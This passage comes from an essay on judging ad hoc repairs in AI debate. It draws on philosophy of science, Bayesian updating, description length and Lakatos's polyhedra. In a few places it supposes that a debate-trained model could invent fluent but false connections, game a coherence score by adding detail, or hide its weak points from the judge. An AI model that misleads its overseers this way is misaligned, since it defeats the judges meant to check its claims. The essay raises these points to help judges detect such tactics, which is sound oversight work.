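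Newton's theory had very strong independent support when Le Verrier relied on it. The claim that bus lanes cut commuting times has nothing comparable, so a judge who follows Schindler should look for the reason in background knowledge. But Newton's theory gave the same kind of reason to believe in Vulcan, which does not exist, as in Neptune, so this criterion cannot tell the two cases apart.

### Why this repair and not another

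Scott (2011), in *Moving Too Fast*, proposes a similar logical criterion. Accepting a repair is ad hoc unless the core of the theory, the auxiliary assumptions that survive the objection, and the new evidence together entail the repair or entail that it is highly probable. The Vulcan and Neptune hypotheses both meet this criterion.

In one of Scott's failing cases, from the seventeenth century, Franciscus Linus believed that nature contains no vacuums, but a glass tube of mercury standing in a pool of mercury seemed to have an empty space at the top. Linus proposed that an invisible substance, the funiculus, filled the space and held up the mercury. Scott points out that he could equally have proposed that the glass had tiny holes, that some gases pass through glass, or that mercury gives off a vapor. Nothing he accepted favored the funiculus over these. She thinks a scientist in this position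 may investigate such a hypothesis or use it as a placeholder, but would be mistaken to accept it.

A judge can therefore ask a model why it chose this repair rather than another that would remove the objection equally well. The delays in the survey could have come from roadworks, a badly drawn sample or a week of heavy rain. The opponent has a strong incentive to list such alternatives, so the judge does not have to think of them all.

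Scott's criterion can be too lenient on a bad theory. Some believers accept both the biblical date of the first human and the reliability of carbon dating. When they learned of human-like fossils older than that date, they concluded that the fossils came from creatures without souls. This follows from what they already believed, so Scott says the repair is not ad hoc, although she agrees that people should abandon the theory. Schindler's requirement that the supporting theory have evidence would probably rule out the repair. A judge needs a requirement like this because a consistent set of false beliefs can entail many repairs.

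### Planck's quantum and the Higgs boson

Max Planck introduced the idea that energy comes in discrete amounts, or quanta, to account for the radiation given off by an ideal hot body. According to Schindler, Planck did so ad hoc and was not happy about it, and physicists worked for decades on a theory that would explain why energy is quantized. Yet the idea was right and became part of the foundations of physics. Schindler concludes that the rule against ad hoc hypotheses is not absolute. Scientists may use one when they have nothing better that fits the data, and doing so can prompt them to find the missing theory.

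Scott denies that Planck's step was ad hoc. Planck's formula had to agree with an earlier law, due to Wilhelm Wien, at the wavelengths where that law was accurate, and she argues that this left him no choice about the constant he introduced. Scott and Schindler disagree partly about how much the data can contribute to justifying a repair. Scott counts the evidence among the premises, so a repair passes if it is the only one that fits, while Schindler wants a theory that makes the repair credible. If an argument shows that no alternative fits, a judge can count that in the repair's favor, but the claim is hard to check and easy to make without support.

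In the standard model of particle physics, the Higgs mechanism accounts for the masses of elementary particles. Friederich, Harlander and Karaca (2014), in *Philosophical perspectives on ad hoc hypotheses and the Higgs mechanism*, collected physicists' reasons for calling it ad hoc. The Higgs boson would be the only elementary particle with no spin. The mechanism relies on symmetry breaking, which physicists put in by hand here, although in all other known cases it arises from the behavior of composite systems. The mechanism also has many adjustable parameters, 13 by one physicist's count. If the standard model remains valid up to the highest energies, two contributions to the boson's mass have to cancel to about 34 orders of magnitude, for no known reason.

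On July 4, 2012, two teams at CERN announced a new particle with the properties expected of the Higgs boson. Friederich and colleagues concluded that the mechanism was no longer ad hoc, because it now had independent evidence. Schindler replies that the discovery resolved none of the four complaints, so the mechanism is as ad hoc as before. He seems right about what physicists had objected to. But a judge who has to decide whether the Higgs boson exists should give the discovery far more weight than the complaints, which are mainly reasons to look for a deeper theory. That search may not yield anything less arbitrary, since Friederich and colleagues note that the best-studied extension of the standard model needs more than 100 new parameters.

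### Votsis's measure

Votsis turned his idea of disjointed parts into a numerical score to make it computable. He thought people's intuitions about the term "ad hoc" conflict too much to settle its meaning, so he set out to measure a single fault that many ad hoc hypotheses share. He named it monstrousness, after the monster in *Frankenstein*, because a hypothesis with this fault consists of parts that do not belong together.

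Roughly, a content part of a hypothesis is a weaker claim that the hypothesis implies, and two parts are disjointed if evidence for one has no bearing on the other. Disjointed parts must therefore not jointly imply a basic fact that neither implies alone, since evidence for that fact would support both. For example, a fire that needs both a spark and a gas leak is evidence of each, even if sparks and leaks occur independently. Votsis also applies these conditions to the consequences of each part, since two statements can be independent overall and still have related components.

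To score a hypothesis, one divides its content between two groups in every possible way. For each division, one pairs every relevant consequence of one group with every relevant consequence of the other, and counts the disjointed pairs:

m = disjointed pairs in all divisions ÷ all pairs in all divisions

A score of 0 means that everything is connected, and a score of 1 that nothing is.

Suppose a model's defense of the bus lanes contains three statements, which we treat as indivisible for simplicity: contractors dug up Mill Street (R), buses on Mill Street ran late (L), and the mayor was born on a Tuesday (M). R and L make each other more probable, and M is unrelated to both.

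| Division | Pairs to compare | Disjointed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| R / L and M | R with L, R with M, R with "L and M" | 1 |
| L / R and M | L with R, L with M, L with "R and M" | 1 |
| M / R and L | M with R, M with L, M with "R and L" | 3 |

The score is 5/9, or about 0.56. Without the mayor's birthday, the only pair is R with L, and the score is 0. The measure therefore detects irrelevant padding, such as the true fact about falling bodies in Votsis's Zeus example. It also depends only on content, so a model cannot improve the score by rewording the argument or rearranging its parts.

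But the model can improve its score by adding detail. If it also mentions that taxis avoided Mill Street, a statement connected to both R and L, the score drops to 19/55, or about 0.35, although the mayor's birthday is still there. The measure might catch careless padding, but a completely invented story scores 0 if its parts are connected to one another, and a language model can easily write one. Votsis himself notes that the measure also ignores how strongly two parts are connected.

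The measure is impractical because it uses objective probabilities, meaning how often things really happen or how strongly they tend to happen, and people rarely know these. Votsis suggests looking only at logical relations instead, because they are easier to check. The check is whether two parts, or any of their consequences, are logically independent, and whether the parts together imply a new basic fact. He expects this to give only hints. The hints could be poor in everyday arguments, where most of the connections are causal. "Contractors dug up Mill Street" does not logically imply that any bus was late, so a logical check could miss the connection that makes the explanation plausible.

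### Whether "ad hoc" records taste

Holton doubted that scientists judge ad hoc hypotheses by any single standard. He found that they described the ones they accepted as "reasonable", "natural" or "elegant", and the ones they rejected as "artificial", "contrived" or "ugly". Scientists also disagreed about the same hypothesis, and one scientist could change his mind about it. Hunt (2012) went further in *On Ad Hoc Hypotheses*, concluding that the label "ad hoc" reflects individual scientists' aesthetic sense rather than any established definition. He considered the label meaningless, partly because scientists can withdraw it after new data come in.

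Schindler answers that scientists treat ad hocness as a defect, as Einstein did with the contraction hypothesis. If it were not a defect, anyone could patch any theory at will, and scientists would have no rational way to choose between theories that fit the same data. Disagreement over whether a hypothesis is ad hoc does not show that the question is subjective, because some of the scientists may be wrong. His account also leaves some room for personal judgment, since two scientists can agree on how a hypothesis connects to accepted theories and still differ over which connections matter most.

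This reply is reasonable, but it supports the claim that there is a fact of the matter better than it supports Schindler's account of what that fact is. In Schindler's own survey, lack of coherence had the lowest average agreement of the four proposed marks of ad hocness in all three groups. Schindler and Scott also disagree about Planck. Hunt's point about new data is weaker, because people also change their minds about whether a suspect is guilty as evidence comes in, without concluding that "guilty" is meaningless.

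Smid (2022), in *The Magic of Ad Hoc Solutions*, argues that a solution is ad hoc if it does not explain how the problem arose, or if no good explanation supports it, provided that it is reasonable to demand these explanations. In August 1951, at least five people in the French village of Pont-Saint-Esprit died after eating bread. Someone who believes that all bread nourishes could make an exception for that bread. The exception is true, but it does not explain what went wrong. It makes sense if the bread contained ergot and ergot is a poison. A chemist might go on to ask why ergot is poisonous, while a historian could reasonably stop there. On this account, people can disagree about whether a repair is ad hoc because they expect different explanations, not just because their tastes differ.

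Smid also argues, against Schindler, that deducing a repair from a theory is not enough to save it, because a deduction may explain nothing. This warning is useful because a valid derivation may impress a judge even when it gives no insight into the objection, though explanations can also impress a judge for bad reasons.

### Applying the criterion to a model's argument

The main advantage of the coherentist criterion is that a judge can apply it immediately. Astronomers took half a century to rule out Vulcan, but a judge can ask during the debate what reason there was to expect roadworks in July. But the answer depends on how well the judge knows the subject. A judge who does not know what experts accept may dismiss a repair that any expert would expect, or accept one that experts would find absurd. On specialized questions, the judge may have to learn the background from the debaters. The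 opponent can dispute a false account of it, but then the judge has to settle that dispute too.

A fluent model can also invent a connection between a repair and what is already accepted. Lorentz's defense of the contraction hypothesis shows how respectable such a connection can look. He suggested that the forces between molecules travel through the ether, as electric forces do, so that motion would alter them and change the shapes of bodies. He told Einstein in 1915 that the hypothesis would have seemed less ad hoc if he had stressed this more. But he also said that he had thought of the explanation after the hypothesis, and he had earlier admitted that there was no reason to assume molecular forces behave this way. Lorentz's derivation needed at least eleven additional hypotheses, according to a count by Holton that Smid cites. Lorentz was open about the weak points of his argument, but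 a model trained to win debates isn't rewarded for such candor.

The best protection is to treat the connection as a separate auxiliary assumption and ask for evidence of it. If the model's argument assumes that the city always resurfaces its roads in July, the judge should ask for last year's schedule. Scott considers a subtler trick, in which Linus could have claimed that he had always accepted the statement "if a space appears above the mercury, an invisible substance fills it". In logic, an "if" statement counts as true whenever its first half is false, and Linus had believed that no such space would appear. Scott answers that Linus must give up this statement along with the belief it rested on. A judge should therefore ask whether the model would have accepted the connecting assumption before the objection was raised.

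A judge with access to the model can try to find out by asking a fresh copy when the city usually schedules roadworks, without mentioning the survey or the bus lanes. The judge can also give a copy a rival repair, such as a badly drawn sample, and ask it to explain why that was to be expected. If this explanation is as convincing as the one for the roadworks, the judge should not count either as a reason to believe the repair it supports.

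## What each added assumption costs in probability

When a judge asks what reason there was to expect roadworks in July, the answer is usually between "none" and "a very good one", and probability theory can express it as a number. It can also show how much credibility a core claim should lose when its defender replaces one auxiliary assumption with another. The philosopher Michael Strevens published a simple formula for this in 2001.

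### Strevens's formula

Let *h* be the core claim, *a* an auxiliary assumption, and *d* evidence that contradicts *h* and *a* taken together. In the bus-lane debate, *h* is the claim that the lanes cut commuting times, *a* is the assumption that nothing else slowed traffic during the survey weeks, and *d* is the survey's finding that trips grew longer. P(h) is the judge's probability for *h* before the survey. P(a|h) is the probability of *a* given that *h* is true.

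The survey shows that *h* and *a* are not both true. Strevens's simplification is that it shows nothing else of relevance to *h*. The new probability of the core claim, P(h|d), is then just the probability of *h* given that the pair is false. If *h* is true, the pair is false only when *a* is false, which has probability 1 − P(a|h). The pair had probability P(a|h)P(h) of being true, so its probability of being false was 1 − P(a|h)P(h). Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, combines these:

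P(h|d) = P(h)(1 − P(a|h)) / (1 − P(a|h)P(h))

The result is simpler in terms of odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. If *h* is false then the pair is certainly false, so the new probability that *h* is false is (1 − P(h)) / (1 − P(a|h)P(h)). Dividing the first expression by the second removes the shared denominator:

new odds on *h* = old odds on *h* × (1 − P(a|h))

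The multiplier is the probability that the abandoned assumption was false, given that the core claim is true. A judge who thought before seeing the survey that there was an even chance of some disruption to traffic would halve the odds of the core claim about the bus lanes after seeing it.

Suppose a defender starts with P(h) = 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1, and has to abandon four assumptions one after another. The table gives the probability of the core claim, h, after each refutation, for three levels of credibility of the abandoned assumptions.

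| Refutations | Each P(a\|h) = 0.1 | Each P(a\|h) = 0.5 | Each P(a\|h) = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0.009 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.36 | 0.0009 |

Four repairs can leave the probability of a core claim almost unchanged, or make the claim very improbable. Giving up a single assumption with a probability of 0.9 lowers that probability as much as giving up about 22 assumptions with a probability of 0.1 each. So the number of repairs matters less than how credible each abandoned assumption was before the objection was raised.

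The result also depends on the judge's starting odds. A debate judge with no prior view would start at even odds, and four refutations at 0.5 would lower the probability of the core claim to about 0.06. But each repair the opponent makes raises the odds on *h* by the same rule. If one side gives up four assumptions rated 0.1 and the other gives up one rated 0.9, a judge who started at even odds should favor the side with four repairs, at about 0.87.

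The series assumes that earlier refutations have not already made each new auxiliary doubtful, but often they have. If roadworks explain the first survey, they probably explain a second survey from the same weeks, so the judge should count the improbability of roadworks only once. If a defender needs roadworks for one survey, a careless team for another and a heat wave for a third, the judge should count the improbability of each.

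### When the rescue fits badly or is improbable

Strevens's formula is a special case of a more general rule:

new odds on *h* = old odds on *h* × P(d|h) / P(d|not h)

The last fraction is called the Bayes factor. It compares how strongly one would have expected the evidence if the core claim were true with how strongly one would have expected it otherwise. Since *h* and *a* together rule out *d*, the evidence can occur under *h* only if *a* is false:

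P(d|h) = (1 − P(a|h)) × P(d|h, not a)

The formula therefore holds exactly when P(d|h, not a) equals P(d|not h). This means the evidence must be equally probable under the core claim with some other auxiliary and under the core claim's rivals.

Suppose again that the chance of a disruption to traffic was 0.5. Most disruptions are too small to cancel the benefit of the lanes, so if the lanes work and a disruption occurred, the chance that trips would still grow longer was perhaps 0.2. If the lanes do not work, the chance of longer trips was perhaps 0.5. The Bayes factor is then 0.5 × 0.2 / 0.5, or 0.2, and the probability of the core claim falls from 0.9 to 0.64, compared with 0.82 under Strevens's formula.

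Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman objected in 2005 that Strevens's simplification is much stronger than it appears. Strevens replied that they had misread his central claim, since he wanted to isolate the part of the evidence's effect that comes from refuting the pair. Both points seem right. The formula correctly gives one factor, but a judge deciding whether to believe *h* needs the other too. In a debate the other factor will often be below 1, because an opponent will look for evidence that its own side explains well. *The Quine-Duhem Thesis* compares Strevens's Bayesian treatment with an earlier one by the philosopher Jon Dorling and favors Dorling's.

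Gershman assumes that *h* together with the remaining auxiliaries makes the evidence certain, which is a stronger assumption than the formula needs. He defends the assumption by supposing that people expect only a few auxiliary hypotheses to be probable, and these to predict the data almost without exception. Some evidence supports this. In one experiment he describes, four-year-olds who saw a cause produce its effect only some of the time inferred that something hidden was blocking it. According to Gershman, once such a reasoner has seen *d*, nearly all the probability goes to auxiliaries that fit it.

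What the reasoner believes after seeing the evidence does not seem to justify the assumption, because the Bayes factor depends on how probable the evidence was beforehand. Suppose that, if *h* is true and *a* is false, exactly one of a hundred equally likely explanations is at work, and only one of the hundred would have produced *d*. Given *h* and not-*a*, a reasoner who sees *d* can be sure which explanation was at work, but the probability of *d* was still only 1 in 100. This matters for judging language models, because a fluent model can nearly always find the one explanation that fits.

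An improbable rescue can therefore leave the core claim much less probable, even if it fits the evidence perfectly. Suppose the judge learns that there were no disruptions in the survey weeks, and the model replies that officials altered the survey's records. If the lanes work, tampering is the only explanation left, and its chance was perhaps 1 in 100. Tampering would certainly have produced the reported result, but the Bayes factor is still only 0.01 / 0.5, or 0.02, and the probability of the core claim falls from 0.9 to about 0.15.

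In *Evidence and Elimination*, Costa (2025) uses the same reasoning to explain why adjustable assumptions count against a theory. The probability a theory gives the evidence is an average over all the possible settings of its adjustable parts, weighted by how probable each setting was. If the roadworks could equally well have been on any of 20 streets, the roadworks explanation gives only a 1 in 20 chance to delays on the street where they occurred. Moving the roadworks to that street after seeing the delays makes the fit perfect but does not change the average. This penalty would not apply if the city's schedule had already named the street.

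### Glorious and desperate rescues

*Bayesian Belief Protection* (Poth and Dolega, 2022) summarizes what Strevens concluded when he applied his analysis to ad hoc auxiliary hypotheses. He calls a rescue "glorious" if it correctly shifts most of the blame for a failed prediction onto an auxiliary assumption. Neptune is his example. A rescue is "desperate" if the defender keeps the core claim and discards a clearly better-supported auxiliary. On this account, a defender is justified in blaming the auxiliary only if it was less probable than the core claim. The less probable the auxiliary was, the more glorious the rescue.

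This condition determines which of the two should take more of the blame, but not whether the core claim is still worth believing. Suppose the core claim had a probability of 0.6 and an independent auxiliary had 0.5. After the refutation, the auxiliary takes more of the blame and drops to about 0.29, but the core claim also drops, to about 0.43, and is now more likely false than true. A judge should therefore check the core claim's probability after the refutation as well as how it compares with the auxiliary's.

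By this standard Le Verrier was reasonable both times, because the assumption that astronomers had found every planet was much weaker than Newton's theory. Later evidence distinguished the two cases. The chance that an unrelated planet would turn up within a degree of the longitude Le Verrier gave was about 2 in 360. When Galle and d'Arrest found one there, the discovery restored whatever probability Newton's theory had lost over Uranus. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) states the general point that a successful risky prediction has a large Bayes factor.

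Costa argues that the Vulcan hypothesis lost nearly all its predictive power once the failed searches for the planet were taken into account, whereas general relativity gave the anomaly in Mercury's orbit a high probability without any adjustment. Before 1915 the anomaly, 43 arcseconds per century, only modestly weakened Newton's theory because nobody could name a rival theory that made it likely. This suggests that a debater weakens a theory more by offering a better explanation of the evidence than by pointing out that the theory fits the evidence badly.

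### How a rational believer resists evidence

In Gershman's analysis, hypotheses differ only in their prior probability and their likelihood, which is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. "Ad hoc" is just a label for hypotheses with a low prior and a high likelihood. Good and bad ad hoc hypotheses differ only in how low the prior is and how high the likelihood is.

This account can accommodate the criteria that other philosophers proposed. Schindler requires a reason to believe a repair, which is largely a requirement that its prior probability not be low. An independent test supplies a further Bayes factor. Gershman denies that ad hocness is a separate defect. He may be right, but the other criteria remain useful because they give a judge a way to estimate the prior and the Bayes factors.

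Gershman's main conclusion is that resistance to contrary evidence does not by itself show that someone is irrational. A believer who starts with a high P(h) and a low P(a|h) can lose one auxiliary after another and barely change their mind, as in the first column of the table. In a 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two fictional studies, one finding that it deters crime and the other that it does not. Supporters became more convinced that it deters crime, and opponents became more convinced that it doesn't. Psychologists often took this as a clear sign of irrationality, but later researchers showed that a rational reader could respond the same way if they thought some researchers distort their findings. Such a reader would take an unwelcome study as evidence of biased research rather than evidence about the death penalty.

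People can also adjust how they assign blame when they know more about where the evidence comes from. Gershman and three colleagues had participants choose between two mines, each with a fixed chance of yielding gold or rocks. Some participants knew that a tycoon sometimes replaced the contents with gold, and others knew that a bandit sometimes replaced them with rocks. Neither group knew when this happened. Participants learned more from finding rocks in the tycoon's version than in the bandit's, because the tycoon never added rocks, so any they found had to come from the mine itself. They also showed an overall bias toward optimism, which the tycoon and bandit stories do not explain.

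None of this shows that people who resist evidence are usually being rational. Gershman says motivated reasoning could explain many of the same findings, and that no systematic study has independently measured people's priors, likelihoods and available hypotheses. The formula also takes P(a|h) as given, which is a more pressing problem for a judge. Mayo argues in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics* that the Bayesian treatment therefore does not solve Duhem's problem of which hypothesis to blame. She thinks scientists often do solve it by using statistical methods to test an auxiliary assumption separately.

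One of Gershman's own examples illustrates her point. In the 1920s Hans Pettersson's assistants reported flashes on a screen that indicated charged particles, while Ernest Rutherford's assistants saw none in similar experiments. Rutherford's side could have dismissed the other team as careless, which is Popper's third stratagem. Instead James Chadwick showed that Pettersson's assistants reported just as many flashes when no particles could have been emitted. After that, Rutherford's side could give up the assumption that those assistants were reliable with little loss of probability, whatever anyone had thought of it before. Bayesians can easily accept this example, since Chadwick's test is more evidence about *a*. But the grounds for rejecting the assumption came from the test, and a judge who merely guesses at P(a|h) has done no comparable test. The judge can at least repeat the calculation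 with a high and a low guess, and ask for evidence about the auxiliary if the verdict changes.

### Conspiracy theories

Poth and Dolega apply the analysis to conspiracy theories, which have a reputation for explaining everything away. Someone who believes that Princess Diana is still alive has to explain the photographs of her funeral. These contradict the belief only if the media reported honestly, so the believer can give up that assumption and propose a cover-up. According to Poth and Dolega, the rules of probability permit this if the believer's initial probabilities were as they should be, so it is not in itself a mistake in reasoning.

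Suppose a judge initially assigns a probability of 0.1 to Diana being alive and, if she is, 0.2 to a cover-up with a faked funeral. The photographs rule out her being alive without a cover-up, so the probability that she is alive drops to about 0.02. If a believer replies that the photographs don't weaken their claim because they always assumed a cover-up, then their core claim was that Diana is alive *and* that there was a cover-up, which should have started at 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.02. Building a rescue into the core claim lowers its initial probability by about as much as adding the rescue later would have. A debate judge should watch for this, because a model's opening statement can already include the answer to a likely objection.

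Poth and Dolega's example of a successful rescue comes from the Watergate scandal. The Nixon administration denied involvement in the 1972 break-in at the Democratic National Committee's headquarters. Those who suspected a conspiracy had to assume a cover-up, which the Oval Office tapes later confirmed. Their example of a desperate rescue comes from the theory that Bill Gates planned the COVID-19 pandemic to implant microchips through vaccines. When a photograph showed Gates being vaccinated, a believer could reply that he had bribed a nurse to inject saline.

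Poth and Dolega call this rescue desperate if the believer already had great trust in healthcare workers. But the formula uses P(a|h), the believer's trust in those workers *if Gates had planned the pandemic*, which could be very low. A believer who gives the Gates theory a probability of 0.9 and puts this conditional trust at 0.1 would lower the theory's probability only to 0.89 under Strevens's formula. Poth and Dolega answer that people should set their initial probabilities by the historical track record. Newton's theory had earned a high prior through many successes, and the Gates theory has not. This requirement is sensible, but it isn't part of the formula, and judges will need to apply it with their own probabilities rather than the arguer's.

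Many conspiracy theories need a growing number of rescues. Gershman discusses Holocaust deniers, who have to explain why the number of Jews in Europe fell by six million. If they say that these people emigrated, immigration statistics contradict them. If they say that the statistics are false, they need a third claim to explain why anyone falsified them. Even if each claim had a 1 in 20 chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all three are true would be 1 in 8,000.

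Other theories rely on a single assumption that covers everything, such as that the authorities lie. Poth and Dolega use this to explain why people who believe one conspiracy theory tend to believe others. It also means that the believer doesn't need a new auxiliary for each refutation. After the first, they already distrust official sources, so a second official denial barely lowers the probability they assign to the theory.

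A core belief can lose some probability every time one of its hypotheses is disconfirmed and still remain probable, because the losses can shrink. Poth and Dolega's conclusion that repeated disconfirmation must eventually bring down the belief system therefore does not follow. Suppose a believer starts at 0.9, the first abandoned assumption has a probability of 0.1, and each later one has half the probability of the one before, as the believer expects less and less of official sources. The core belief falls at every step but never goes below about 0.88. So a judge cannot rely on repeated refutation to defeat such a belief. The warning sign is that the theory has stopped ruling anything out, and the remedy is to ask its defender for a prediction that could fail.

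### Penalties for complexity in statistics

Statisticians also charge a theory for its added assumptions. The principle of minimum description length, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, treats learning from data as a problem of compression. *The Minimum Description Length Principle for Pattern Mining* (2020) gives the basic two-part version, in which the best model M for data D is the one that minimizes:

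L(M) + L(D|M)

L(M) is the number of bits needed to describe the model, and L(D|M) is the number needed to describe the data given the model. An efficient code uses −log₂ *p* bits to describe an event of probability *p*, so an event with a probability of 1/8 takes 3 bits. L(M) therefore corresponds to a prior probability and L(D|M) to a likelihood, and the model with the highest product of the two gives the shortest total description. An added assumption with a probability of 1 in 100 adds about 6.6 bits to the description of the model, so it is worth including only if it shortens the description of the data by more than that.

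Akaike's criterion subtracts one point from a model's score for each adjustable parameter. Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober introduced it to philosophers in 1994, arguing that it helps explain why simpler and less ad hoc theories make better predictions.

Suppose someone claims that a coin is fair and then sees 60 heads in 100 tosses. They could repair the claim by saying that the coin is biased, with the bias chosen to fit the tosses. The fair-coin model has no adjustable parameters and takes exactly 100 bits to describe the tosses. The biased-coin model has one parameter, the bias. Stating it to the nearest tenth takes about 3.5 bits, because there are 11 possible values. The table compares the two models for 60 heads and for 70. Higher Akaike scores and shorter descriptions are better.

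| Result | Measure | Fair coin | Biased coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 heads | Akaike score | −69.3 | −68.3 |
| 60 heads | Description length | 100 bits | 100.6 bits |
| 70 heads | Akaike score | −69.3 | −62.1 |
| 70 heads | Description length | 100 bits | 91.6 bits |

With 70 heads, both methods favor the biased coin. With 60, they favor different models, though not by much. Akaike's criterion estimates how well a model will predict new data, whereas description length corresponds to how probable the model is. For judging repairs, description length matches Strevens's formula more closely, because a description-length code can penalize an improbable assumption more than a probable one. Akaike's criterion applies the same penalty to every parameter, however far-fetched.

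But someone has to choose the code used to measure description length. *Algorithmic causal structure emerging through compression* (2025) repeats a result from the statistician Peter Grünwald's textbook, that any code for a model's parameters corresponds to some prior distribution. A judge who uses description length therefore still has to decide how probable an assumption was.

Akaike's criterion has a loophole that resembles ad hoc rescue. After seeing 60 heads, someone could propose a model in which the chance of heads is exactly 0.6. It has no adjustable parameters and fits as well as the best biased coin, so it scores better than either model in the table. Forster and Sober recognized this difficulty, known as the sub-family problem. *Simplicity and the sub family problem for model selection*, a later paper, argues that weighing fit against simplicity works only for models that we had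 a positive reason to consider independently of the current data. So the statistical penalty cannot replace the demand for an independent reason.

The number of words in a model's argument is a poor measure of its complexity. It does not track the number of adjustable parameters, and probable claims are not necessarily shorter to state in English. "Officials faked the survey" is four words long and improbable. "The city resurfaced Mill Street in the second week of July, as its published schedule had announced in March" is much longer, but adding it barely lowers the argument's probability if the schedule exists.

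A debater can shorten a prose argument by leaving out awkward facts. Comparisons of description length don't allow this, because they include only lossless codes, from which one can recover all of the data. Evidence for an assumption also makes an argument longer, even though it makes the assumption more probable. If judges penalized length, a debater would have a reason to leave out that evidence.

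## Repairs in mathematics and philosophy, where no observation decides

Mathematicians and philosophers also repair their claims in reply to objections, and some repairs are better than others. Late buses and contractors' invoices are evidence about whether there were roadworks, but no such observation will show whether a proof is valid or whether lying is always wrong, so a judge of these questions cannot ask for a novel prediction in the ordinary sense. Probabilities are also harder to use, because standard probability theory gives every mathematical truth a probability of 1, whatever doubts the judge has about it.

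### Euler's formula and the hollow cube

Before he wrote about series of scientific theories, Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, studied how mathematicians repaired a theorem about polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. He wrote it as a conversation between a teacher and a class, with the real history in footnotes. In 1750 Leonhard Euler noticed that if a polyhedron has V vertices, E edges and F faces, then V − E + F = 2. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The teacher offers a proof that comes from Augustin-Louis Cauchy:

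1. Imagine that the surface is thin rubber. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat. With one face gone, V − E + F should now be 1. For the cube, 8 − 12 + 5 = 1.
2. Draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total stays the same. The cube needs five diagonals, and 8 − 17 + 10 = 1.
3. Remove the triangles one at a time. Each removal takes away either a face and an edge, or a face, two edges and a vertex, so the total again stays the same. The last triangle gives 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

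A pupil objects that removing a triangle from the middle of the network takes away a face but no edge or vertex. Lakatos calls this a local counterexample, because it refutes a step of the proof but not the conclusion. The teacher then specifies that the triangles must be on the boundary, but the pupil finds an order of removal that still fails. The teacher considers it dishonest to claim he meant something else all along, and now says only that *some* order of removal works. Another pupil points out that nobody has shown that such an order exists. The new step was correct for every polyhedron that passes step 1, as H. Reichardt proved in 1941, 130 years after Cauchy, even though it looks like an ad hoc rescue because it assumes exactly what the proof needs.

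A cube with a smaller cubical hole inside it is a more serious problem. It has 16 vertices, 24 edges and 12 faces, and 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Simon Lhuilier thought of this counterexample in the 1810s after seeing crystals enclosed in other crystals.

A pupil called Delta replies that the hollow cube is "a monster, a pathological case, not a counterexample". He says a polyhedron is a surface, so the hollow cube is two polyhedra, each of which satisfies the formula. The class then suggests two tetrahedra (triangular pyramids) joined along an edge, which form a single surface with V − E + F = 3. Delta amends his definition to require that exactly two faces meet at every edge. A classmate asks why he doesn't just define a polyhedron as something for which V − E + F = 2. Lakatos calls Delta's method monster-barring.

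Another pupil, Beta, accepts the counterexample as an exception and restricts the formula to polyhedra without cavities. When the class brings up a picture frame, he excludes tunnels as well. The teacher asks how he knows his list is complete. Beta then retreats to convex polyhedra, which have no holes or dents. This is safer, but it leaves out many solids that satisfy the formula, such as an L-shaped block (12 − 18 + 8 = 2).

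The teacher finds that the proof fails at step 1, because the hollow cube cannot be stretched flat after losing a face from either of its two surfaces. He makes this step a condition of the theorem, which now covers only polyhedra that can be stretched flat after losing a face. Lakatos calls this lemma-incorporation, a lemma being an intermediate result in a proof.

| Figure | V | E | F | V − E + F | Step that fails |
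|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 8 | 12 | 6 | 2 | None |
| Cube with a cubical hole inside | 16 | 24 | 12 | 4 | 1 |
| Two tetrahedra joined along an edge | 6 | 11 | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| Picture frame with mitered corners | 16 | 32 | 16 | 0 | 1 |
| Small cube standing on a larger one | 16 | 24 | 11 | 3 | 2 |

The teacher's condition also excludes the joined tetrahedra and the picture frame, so he does not need a new repair for each. It shows what these figures have in common and prompts a check of the other steps. Step 2 assumes that every new diagonal cuts a face in two. Someone who doubts this can look for a face that a diagonal does not divide, such as the ring-shaped face on a large cube with a smaller cube standing on it. The repair therefore leads to figures that nobody had in mind when they made it, which is about as close as mathematics comes to a novel prediction.

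Delta's definitions don't necessarily teach us anything, because he chooses each one to exclude a figure he has already seen. Such definitions can still be useful. In 1865 August Möbius published one that excludes the joined tetrahedra, and some modern textbooks repeat it, although Lakatos complains that they don't explain what it was for.

Lemma-incorporation can also go wrong. A cylinder has three faces, two edges and no vertices, and 0 − 2 + 3 = 1. It passes step 1. Without vertices it has no diagonals, so none can fail to cut a face in two, and the theorem, read literally, covers it. The pupil who had mocked Delta's definitions now insists that step 2 always contained a hidden requirement that each face have a diagonal. The requirement is sensible, but he is rewriting history, as he had accused Delta of doing. A classmate proposes adding the same requirement openly.

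A debate with assigned sides rewards Delta's method more than the teacher's. The teacher gives up the core claim, that the formula holds for *all* polyhedra, and defends a narrower one. A model assigned that claim would lose if it did this, but it can keep defending the same sentence by redefining "polyhedron", as Delta does. The judge should ask whether the claim still covers the cases it covered at the start.

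### Repairing a paradox

In philosophy, the objection is often a paradox. On Smid's account, an ad hoc solution lacks an explanation that people can reasonably demand. He intended this account to apply to philosophy as well as science, and people can ask for an explanation without running an experiment.

One of his examples is the Church–Fitch paradox. Philosophers called antirealists hold that every truth can be known. Suppose that Julius Caesar had an even number of hairs when he died, and that nobody knows this. Then it is true that the number was even and nobody knows it was. If every truth can be known, someone could know this one. That person would know both that the number was even and that nobody knows it, which is impossible. So if every truth can be known, every truth is already known, which is absurd.

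Neil Tennant repaired the antirealist's principle by restricting it to propositions that someone could know without contradiction, which excludes the sentence about Caesar. Michael Hand and Jonathan Kvanvig objected that this simply leaves out the cases that cause trouble. They compared it to a solution of Russell's paradox that is too easy. The paradox concerns the set of all sets that are not members of themselves, and the solution is to hold that every description defines a set except when this leads to a contradiction. Tennant answered that his restricted principle is still general and informative.

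Smid sides with the critics, because anyone could protect any principle by excluding whatever contradicts it. Tennant is right that his principle still makes a substantial claim about the truths it doesn't exclude. But he has given no reason, apart from the paradox, to think that the line between knowable and unknowable truths falls where he draws it.

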